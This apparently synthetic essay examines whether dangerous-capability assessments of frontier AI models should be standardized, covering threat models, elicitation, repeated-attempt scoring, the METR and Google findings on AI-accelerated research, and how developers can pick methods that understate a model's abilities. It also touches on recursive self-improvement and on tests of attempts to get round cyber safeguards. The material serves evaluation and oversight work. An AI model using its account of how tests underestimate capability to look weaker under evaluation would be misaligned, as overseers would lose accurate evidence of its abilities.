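# Whether Dangerous Capability Assessment of AI Should Be Standardized

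## What a dangerous capability assessment consists of and which parts could be standardized

A dangerous capability assessment determines whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has abilities that would enable severe harm. Most assessments concern sophisticated cyberattacks, AI research that a model carries out on its own, or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers assess their most advanced models before release. Outside organisations, known as third-party evaluators, also test some of these models, and governments have set up institutes to do so. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a framework that specifies which abilities would require strong safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes how assessments are used in these frameworks.

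Each tester largely uses its own methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* notes that current evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology". Standardization would make some part of the process the same across developers, evaluators or countries, by agreement or by law. An assessment has many parts, and a good reason to standardize one may not apply to another.

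### One assessment from start to finish

This section uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a running example. In 2026, OpenAI, the security firm Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) separately tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Together, their publications illustrate most of the steps in a dangerous capability assessment.

An assessment starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause which harm, by what route, and what stops them now. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls an ability dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", however impressive it may look otherwise. For example, a criminal group may have money and servers but nobody who can find new flaws in a well-defended network. A model that can do that work gives the group the skill it lacks.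 The same model adds less for an intelligence service that already employs such people.

The testers then turn the missing step into an ability they can measure, for example "breaks into a defended company network without human help". The degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure is called its construct validity. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with access to an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. A test of written protocols is a fair test of planning, but using it to judge whether a novice could produce anything would have given the wrong answer for the models in that trial.

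A test set is the fixed collection of questions or tasks in a test, and its contents can determine how large a difference assessors see between two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a set of short challenges, each on a single skill. Astra succeeded 100% of the time on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% and 51% on evading detection. These scores suggest a modest improvement, but two of the three tests could not have shown a larger one because Astra reached the maximum score (a condition called saturation). UK AISI instead used a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's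 *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance. They rewrite instructions, allow more time for reasoning, and build a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They also decide how to handle safeguards. UK AISI switched off Astra's cyber safeguards because a refusal to attack a network doesn't show whether the model could do it. This kind of testing is meant to find the upper limit of an ability, and separate tests measure how well the safeguards hold.

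Testers turn the model's attempts into a score. A program may check whether the model reached its goal, or a person or a second model may grade the output. The score should be reliable, meaning that repeating the test gives about the same result, and testers express the remaining uncertainty as a margin of error. British and US government institutes jointly examined the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave success rates, with 95% confidence intervals, on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known vulnerabilities.

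How testers count repeated attempts matters at least as much as the margin of error. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 5%, that chance is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. A tester could truthfully report 5%, 40% or 92%. The relevant figure depends on the threat model, because an attacker who can try again unnoticed needs only one success.

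The assessors then compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI's framework has a Critical level for cyber abilities. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and execute a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. No test score directly shows that a model meets either condition. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote of its preliminary results for Astra that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Later, in a statement that OODA Loop quotes, the company said it believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two conclusions may be compatible, depending on what each organisation counts as hardened.

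The remaining parts of an assessment are the report and the decision. The report describes what the testers did and concluded, and it is usually all that outsiders see of the work. For Astra, the decision was to require stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that accounts it considers higher-risk face stricter limits.

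### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Astra's success on Zero Energy shows that the model can get in, and no later experiment will change that. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that one team, with one scaffold and one budget, did not get the model to succeed. Yet a developer that wants to release a model without special safeguards usually needs the second kind of result, because it has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

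Chance alone makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model fails all twenty attempts at a task, testers cannot exclude a true success rate of 14% by the usual 95% standard, because a model with that rate would fail all twenty about one time in twenty. An attacker who made twenty attempts with such a model would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. More attempts would let testers exclude lower success rates, but they take more resources and don't address the possibility that better elicitation might have turned the failures into successes.

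*We need a Science of Evals*, an essay by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, centres on this second doubt. When it was written, Google's Gemini Ultra had just overtaken OpenAI's GPT-4 on a widely used knowledge test with the help of a new prompting technique. When both models instead answered each question 32 times and took the majority answer, GPT-4 stayed ahead. Within days, Microsoft published another technique and a slightly higher record. The earlier scores had therefore not shown the limit of what these models could do. The essay also cites an experiment in which small changes in prompt formatting moved the accuracy of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Those models are now obsolete and current ones may be less erratic, but it is always possible that a model failed a test because of how it was tested.

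Assessors cannot prove that a model could never help an attacker, so they test narrower claims, using methods that the Frontier Model Forum sorts into three types. In a relative assessment, testers check whether the new model scores consistently below an older one that its developer already judged safe enough. In a bottleneck assessment, they pick one step the attacker cannot do without, such as practical laboratory skill, and try to show that the model does not supply it. In a threat simulation, people work through a large part of a harmless stand-in for the attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how far they get. These methods depend, respectively, on the assumptions that the older model really was safe, that there is no way around the bottleneck, and that the stand-in resembles the real attack. Testers who choose different assumptions can therefore disagree even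 if their experiments are flawless.

### Five layers that can be made common separately

In the Astra example, testers could agree on at least five parts of the assessment, and they could agree on any one without agreeing on the others. Much of the argument about standardization treats it as a single yes-or-no choice.

Shared definitions of terms such as "hardened", "autonomous" and "without human intervention" would let a reader tell whether OpenAI's conclusion conflicts with Irregular's. Such definitions are easy to agree on and constrain testers very little, but they do not ensure that the tests are good.

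Common procedures would govern how testers work, whatever tasks they use: how much elicitation is enough, how many attempts the model gets, whether safeguards are off. In the example they would rule out a comparison in which one model had fifty attempts and a good scaffold and the other had ten attempts and none. A procedure can be common while the tests stay different. In August 2026, ANSI (2026), the American standards association, announced a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that does exactly this. It sets out a four-stage method by which organisations build their own evaluations. In November NIST followed with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on draft guidance for studies of how much better people perform with a model than without one. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the term some US agencies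 now use for advanced AI.)

A common reporting standard would require every tester to disclose the same facts. Success "in every completed run", for example, is weaker evidence if only three of ten runs were completed than if all ten were. If every report listed the number of runs, the budget, the tools and the state of the safeguards in the same place, an outsider could judge the result without trusting the tester. Better reporting would also make bad tests easier to recognise, though it would not improve them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), describes good reporting as a prerequisite for informed decisions and meaningful oversight.

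The tests themselves could also be standardized. Common tests allow the most direct comparison of any layer, because every developer's models would face the same task, such as attacking Zero Energy. When UK AISI published its results in December 2026, it had scores only for OpenAI's models, but it said it expected to test other companies' models later. Some shared tests are appearing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, which Scale AI built to help US agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. Common tests also carry the largest risk of any layer, because everyone would miss any danger the tests fail to detect.

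Under common thresholds, the same finding would have the same consequence for every company. At present, a second company could obtain Astra's exact results, apply a differently worded threshold and release its model with fewer safeguards. Agreeing on common thresholds requires deciding how much risk is acceptable and who may impose it on whom, which no experiment can settle.

Some layers depend on others, but not the reverse. A common threshold means little if testers can reach or miss it by changing the procedure, and scores on a common test aren't comparable if one tester tries harder than another to elicit the capability. But shared terms and reports are useful even if nothing else is shared.

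### The state of agreement in late 2026, and two opposed views

Official efforts so far address different parts of an assessment. Voluntary guidance in two documents covers procedures and some reporting. The first is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST opened for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The second is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which an international network of government institutes issued in July 2026. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act, requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible but does not name the tests. The United States has gone furthest towards a common test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmarking process to identify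 models based on their cyber abilities.

Apollo Research's essay gives the case for patience. It argues that a field of testing matures in stages, as aviation did. In the early twentieth century, pioneers were still trying to get aircraft to fly, and everyone tested in their own way. Between about 1920 and 1950, the parties involved began to agree on norms, with landmarks such as the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944. Statistical analysis supported the safety standards only after about 1960. Apollo Research calls a field at that last stage "ready for law". Its testers can say what a test measures, how much of the system's possible behaviour it covers, how well the result holds up under other conditions, and how likely a bad outcome is. By that measure, the testing of dangerous capabilities was far from ready. If standards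 were set too soon, a court or regulator might rely on a result that a new prompt could overturn.

The essay is old by the standards of the field, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) supports its diagnosis. The paper finds "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and attributes it to the pace of technical change. This weakens the hope that a few more years will bring maturity, because AI is changing much faster than aircraft did. The aviation comparison also favours early action. The United States passed its Air Commerce Act more than thirty years before the stage that Apollo Research calls mature, so in aviation the law came first and helped the field mature.

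Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023 and now heads the company Axiomatic AI, makes the opposing case. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that the abilities of AI systems are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them, and that the gap widens while experts wait. He wants NIST's AI centre to publish a public tier of standard tests alongside the classified process. (Taylor calls it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; an NSA release (2026) gives its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Engineers working alongside the developers' teams would build the tests, starting with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of synthetic material. Federal agencies would then buy only systems that come with evidence from those tests. Taylor's precedent is NIST's programme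 for validating cryptographic modules, which has run since 1995 and created a market for trustworthy ones. He objects to the alternative, a standards body funded by the leading companies, because it "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured".

Taylor answers the objection that published tests show an adversary what to evade by arguing that cryptography settled the question long ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them for that reason. The comparison works well for methods but less well for test sets, because a cipher stays strong when everyone knows how it works, while a test set loses its value once the models being tested have seen the questions.

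The two positions are closer on some parts of an assessment than on others. Apollo Research proposes that academics and companies start by defining basic terms, and nothing in its argument counts against fuller reports. The positions conflict over tests whose results carry consequences. Taylor wants suppliers to state which constraints they checked, by what method and "within what uncertainty bounds". Apollo Research doubts that evaluators can give honest bounds for a claim that a model lacks an ability.

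## Why developers' results cannot be compared, and what common methods would change

Developers who publish scores on the same test have usually run it differently. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of 500 software tasks, Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and gave it tools for running commands, editing files and planning. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off reasoning. It enabled reasoning for Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 runs, then went back to averaging five for later models. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks and averaged four runs for its o3-mini. Each choice is defensible, but anyone comparing the published scores is comparing models tested under different conditions. Testers of dangerous capabilities face the same choices.

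### Choices that move a score while the model stays the same

The choice of tasks probably mattered little in this case. A model that solved 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks would score between 76% and 81% on the full test, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it solved. Leaving out tasks could matter far more if the test were small or if the missing tasks were mainly the hardest ones.

The way testers count attempts can change a score much more. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a model that solves a task in 10% of attempts succeeds at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time, so two testers could honestly report 10% and 65% for the same model. A tester who counts a success only when most of the ten attempts are correct would record one in about every 7,000 sets of ten.

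A reader can't convert one of these figures into another from the headline number alone. For example, suppose a model averages 10% on a test of 100 tasks. If it has a 10% chance on every task, allowing ten attempts at each raises its expected score to 65%. If it always solves the same ten tasks and never the other ninety, its score stays at 10%. A reader would need the results for each task to know which case applies.

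A single table sometimes combines results counted in different ways. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* compared the model's single-attempt result on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with best-of-32 results for its rivals. The mismatch probably put Google's model at a disadvantage. Google disclosed it in a note, but someone who copied only the numbers would miss the note.

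Budgets cause a subtler problem, because testers can equalise them in more than one way. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gave Google's Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same overall score of 53. Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens (the word fragments models write in) per task, and Astra used 27,000, so a strict token limit would probably have hurt Argon more. But Argon cost $1.99 per task at its launch discount and Astra cost $3.26, so an equal spending limit would have favoured Argon. At Argon's full price of $3.98, the same spending limit would favour Astra. An attacker is likely to care more about money and time than tokens, so a common token limit could be easy to enforce but represent an attacker's constraints poorly.

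Larger budgets also reveal abilities that smaller ones miss. In its guidance on automated testing, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, cites UK AISI work in which higher budgets produced higher success rates on cyber tasks. It also warns that hosting providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because they compress the model or limit how much text it can take in at once. Two testers who report the same model name may therefore have tested different systems.

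The effort that testers put into prompts and scaffolds also varies, partly because of deadlines. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates 2025, described three tiers of testing. Light automated tests took a few days, standard tests with manual elicitation took one to two weeks, and the most intensive tests could take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier led to testing in the next. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it gives the most elicitation to models that already look dangerous. If testers then compare each model's best score, some of the gap between a worrying model and a reassuring one may come from the extra weeks of work. UK AISI listed how much effort to spend on each model, and how that affects comparisons, as an unresolved question.

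Refusals can make a capable model look weak. If a model could solve 60% of a set of cyber tasks but refuses half of them at random, a tester who counts refusals as failures will report 30%. That figure may be a fair estimate of what an ordinary user would get, but it underestimates what someone who stole the model could do after removing its safeguards.

Finally, different graders can give the same answers different scores. A strict program may reject a correct answer because of its format, and an AI grader may accept a confident answer that an expert would mark wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows the kind of detail a common protocol needs. For one health test, it specifies 525 tasks, four repeats, GPT-5.4 as the grader and a score adjusted for answer length. For a science test, it specifies 70 problems, five repeats and an official grading server. Without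 the length adjustment, the same answers on the health test might produce a different ranking of models.

Many of these choices depend on who the attacker is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) found that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or specify them inconsistently. Zhang proposes that testers describe the attacker before they start, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This profile would give testers a reason for choosing one attempt or fifty, and a budget of $100 or $100,000. Readers could also use it to see when two results differ because the testers assumed different attackers.

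### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In autumn 2026, two assessments of how much AI was accelerating AI research appeared to disagree. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced models, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI may be accelerating research more at one company than the other, but the assessors also measured different things.

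METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

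Other defensible analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An analyst who got 1.1 might well have reported no significant speed-up, as Google did, and one who got 2.9 would have reported that progress had nearly tripled. The range of results from this one investigation therefore covers both companies' headline findings.

The estimate also depended on which models were included. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models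 alone, a reader could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump and then continued at its old pace.

Google used its own internal index. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that this index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon, however, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. METR explained Anthropic's acceleration differently. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

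They also asked different questions. A speed-up of AI research can mean faster improvement in the models, faster discovery of better training methods, or faster work by researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much these quantities can differ. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic investigation.

Suppose that growth in computing power and better methods each contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, triple their earlier contribution. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of research labour. Tripling that rate then takes nine times as much labour.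 An assessor could therefore report the same change as a twofold, threefold or ninefold speed-up, depending on whether they measure total progress, progress in methods or the equivalent increase in labour.

On the same assumptions, doubling every researcher's speed would speed up progress in methods by about 41% and overall progress by only about 21%. An index with METR's range of uncertainty could easily be too imprecise to detect a 21% increase. Google could therefore be getting substantial help from AI in parts of its research and still see no significant acceleration in its research as a whole.

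Cotra estimates that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, and notes that staff informally report about twelvefold. This agreement only weakly supports the estimate. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It cited the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and earlier research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

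Some of the disagreement may still reflect a real difference between the companies. Anthropic may have automated more of its research or found more valuable ways to use its models. Google's position may also have changed during the autumn. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google's AI laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He was referring to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. His statement is compatible with the October report if this help was limited to particular parts of the work or grew after Google assessed Argon.

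Common methods would narrow these possibilities. An evaluator could put both companies' models, including unreleased ones, on one index and compare the same two periods, which would remove the differences in tests, dates and choice of models. If Anthropic's curve still bent upwards and Google's did not, a real difference would be much more likely, though one company might still tune its models to the tests more than the other. The comparison would not show how much of any acceleration came from AI. To judge that, METR relied partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't check its reasoning or repeat it at Google. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful. METR noted that Anthropic's are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are getting harder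 to measure.

These differences matter because Anthropic has a threshold that depends on the result. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. These estimates are all too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

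In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The assessors were looking at much the same data from one company. A common index would not have settled the matter without a rule for cases where the margin of error includes the threshold.

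### Identical settings and equal elicitation

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends standardizing only part of the testing process. It separates generating answers, which covers prompts and model settings, from evaluating them, which covers scoring criteria and graders. It says evaluation "should always be comparable", because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the graders. How strictly testers should standardize generation depends on what they want to learn. To learn how models respond to a particular prompt, they should keep the prompt constant. To learn what each model can do, a constant prompt may be unsuitable, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities.

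Suppose two models, A and B, take the same test of attack planning. With a fixed prompt written by people who had mostly worked with A, A scores 60% and B scores 30%. The testers then spend a week improving the prompt for each model, after which A scores 62% and B scores 61%. The first scores are a good estimate of what a casual user of the fixed prompt would get from each model. The second scores better estimate what a determined attacker could get, and they show that B is about as dangerous as A.

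Such a reversal occurred in the comparison of Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 described earlier. Which model scored higher depended on the prompting technique. Testing both models with identical settings produced a clear ranking but did not show the best performance of either.

Testing models with identical settings tends to underestimate dangerous capabilities, because a badly suited prompt can easily make a model look less capable than it is but rarely makes one look more capable. If a regulator applied a 50% threshold to models A and B and allowed only the fixed prompt, B would score below the threshold and pass without extra safeguards. Attackers would have no reason to keep using a prompt on which B performs poorly.

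Testers can give each model the same working hours, computing budget or number of prompt revisions, but this doesn't guarantee equal elicitation, because the same effort may bring out more of one model's ability than another's. A team will usually get more from a model it knows well, which gives a developer an advantage over outside testers. Ideally, testers would bring every model equally close to its best possible performance, but nobody knows what that performance is. Testers may also overstate a model's ability if they refine a prompt on the same tasks they use for the final score, so both UK AISI and the network advise them to use separate tasks for refinement and scoring.

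Generating answers and scoring them overlap more than the network's distinction suggests. Allowing a model ten attempts increases its budget, which is part of generation, but counting the best of the ten is a scoring rule, so a common scoring rule would also settle part of the budget. Even an identical grader can score models unequally if it requires a format that only some of them normally use. Testers would have to read failed attempts to find such cases, then either correct the grader for every model or tell each model clearly which format to use.

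A tester who wants both kinds of comparison can produce two scores, one from a standard prompt, scaffold and budget, and another from the best setup the tester could find within a stated amount of effort. The standard score would show how models compare under the same conditions, and the tailored score would be the better basis for decisions about safeguards. A large gap between them would also suggest that more work might raise the tailored score further.

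### Who needs comparable results

Testers who follow a common protocol have less time to investigate what is peculiar to one model. Whether comparability is worth that loss depends on the decision the results will inform. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) expects agreement among institutes to make evaluations more comparable and to help governments and businesses assess AI. It also summarises advice from France's institute for AI evaluation that testers first ask what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step.

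A regulator who applies one threshold to several companies needs comparable results, because otherwise the company with the least thorough testers could face the lightest requirements. This could happen even if every tester is sincere, though a company might also choose a weak method on purpose. A buyer choosing between two models also needs comparable results, mainly under conditions that resemble the buyer's own use. If a hospital would run either model with the same software and safeguards, comparing the models in that setup is more useful to it than estimating the upper limit of each model's capabilities.

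Tracking trends requires results that are comparable over time. This is harder than comparing current models, because better scaffolds and larger budgets can look like progress in the models themselves. When testers change their method, they can retest some older models with the new method to see how much of the increase in scores remains. Without this overlap, scores from before and after the change cannot be reliably compared. In the Anthropic case, if the company's older scores were too low, a later improvement in testing could look like faster AI progress.

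A developer deciding what safeguards one model needs often doesn't have to compare it with other companies' models. If the model breaks into a well-defended network under realistic conditions, the developer has reason to require strong safeguards, whatever a competitor's model would have scored. The test needs to resemble the threat, and the testers need to try hard enough to find out what the model can do. Requiring a common prompt or a small common budget could make the developer's decision worse.

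The exception is a developer that calls its new model safe because it scores below an older one. That argument requires testing both models with the same tasks, the same grader and equally serious elicitation. But the developer can do this by retesting the old model alongside the new one, without having to agree on methods with anyone else.

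## How a developer can pick a favourable method, and what a common minimum prevents

Developers want high scores on most AI tests because high scores attract customers. But a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities usually benefits them more, because they can then release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards. A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything in its report by giving the model one attempt instead of ten, continuing to use an old scaffold, or counting refusals as failures.

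Favourable method selection means choosing, among defensible ways of testing, the one that gives the result the developer wants. Innocent differences in method also change scores, but they don't consistently favour the developer. The incentive to make a model look less dangerous has limits. A company that sells security tools may want to show off its model's cyber skills, and OpenAI said publicly that it believed GPT-6 Astra met the company's own Critical threshold.

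### How much a free choice of method is worth

Suppose a model's true score on a hazard test is 50, and its developer must add strong safeguards if the reported score is 45 or higher. The developer can choose among several defensible testing methods, each of which gives the true score on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If it commits to one method in advance, it will report 50 on average, but if it tries several and reports the lowest result, its average reported score will be lower.

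If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the lowest result is on average 0.56s below the true value with two methods, 1.03s with four and 1.54s with ten. With s = 8, the lowest of four results averages about 42 and the lowest of ten about 38, both under the threshold. Most of the advantage comes from the first few alternatives, so a rule that cut the developer's options from ten to four would still leave it with two thirds of the advantage.

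A single method would put this model below 45 about 27% of the time. The lowest of four methods would do so 71% of the time, and the lowest of ten 95% of the time.

In practice the errors are rarely independent, because the methods often share the same questions or the same grader. Part of each error is common to all the methods and part is specific to one, and a developer can exploit only the specific part by choosing among them. If the correlation between any two methods is ρ, the average gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of four averages about 44, still just under the threshold. With a correlation of 0.75, it averages about 46. If the methods were perfectly correlated, the developer would gain nothing by choosing among them, though they could all share the same error.

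This calculation probably understates the problem, because it assumes that every method is right on average, whereas weak elicitation nearly always underestimates a model's capabilities. A developer that knows from earlier models which setup gives low scores can use that setup again without running the others, so an auditor who later searched the company's files would find no discarded results.

### Selective reporting on a public leaderboard

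Some of the best evidence on selective reporting comes from a test on which developers want high scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish the rating of only one. Among versions tested between January and March 2025, it identified 27 private ones from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

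The researchers then measured how much a developer can gain from a second submission. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a developer that published only the higher rating would have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and developers are entitled to release their better model. But the highest-scoring version has probably also been lucky, so its published rating will tend to be too high.

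Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few comparisons. This gave them an interest in the result, but other developers could repeat the experiment with identical copies.

The study proves that some developers could choose which version to publish and that choosing the highest-scoring one would have raised their ratings. It doesn't prove that Meta did this, because the researchers couldn't see the private versions' scores. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

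It would be harder to prove that a developer picked favourable results in a dangerous capability assessment than on Chatbot Arena, which has a record of every version that developers submit. A developer that tests its own model for hazards may hold the only record of the runs.

### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can test a model with its safeguards off, on, or both ways. If it wants a reassuring result, it could test both ways and publish only the more reassuring one.

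Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, examined what six developers had published, mostly about models from 2024. OpenAI reported results both with and without safeguards for its o1 model. Google reported dangerous capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but did not say how often it still refused, and it published no results with safeguards. Meta said in one sentence that it had found no meaningful help for malicious actors from Llama 3.1, but did not specify which version it had tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of tests with or without safeguards.

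The researchers also ran both kinds of test on four models. They estimated dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry, which the models almost never refused. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, then kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. On the multiple-choice questions, o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with 10–15%.

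Readers would conclude that o1 was about as safe as Gemini if they saw only the refusal results, but would group it with GPT-4o if they saw only the knowledge test. Each result matters for a different decision. If o1's knowledge is dangerous, OpenAI has to protect the model from theft and from users who get around its refusals, even if those refusals work well for ordinary users.

These figures suggest that the developers' omissions fit inconsistency at least as well as they fit selection of favourable results. Google published no result without safeguards, although its model scored lowest of the four on dangerous knowledge. Anthropic published no result with safeguards, although its model refused most requests. OpenAI published both for o1, although the refusals alone would have looked better. However, the figures come from one small chemistry test, and the companies' internal results on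 other hazards may have looked different.

Requiring developers to publish results both with and without safeguards would help in either case, because readers need both and developers could no longer choose which to report. Outsiders can already see some of each for Astra, since UK AISI tested its cyber abilities with safeguards off and OpenAI published a refusal rate. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice also asked developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards.

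### Discretion in companies' own rules and reports

A developer's own safety framework will seldom stop it from choosing its assessment method. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most wrote that they "may consider" important steps or would take them "as appropriate", and several measured their risk relative to competitors. Some had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

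The researchers graded the companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do. They took their criteria from a risk management proposal that one of the researchers helped write. Low scores are therefore weak evidence of careless testing, but they show that many companies left themselves free to choose how to test.

This freedom matters more when laws rely on the frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Such a law gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a company that promises little is less likely to violate its framework. A common minimum would remove that advantage, because companies wouldn't choose its wording.

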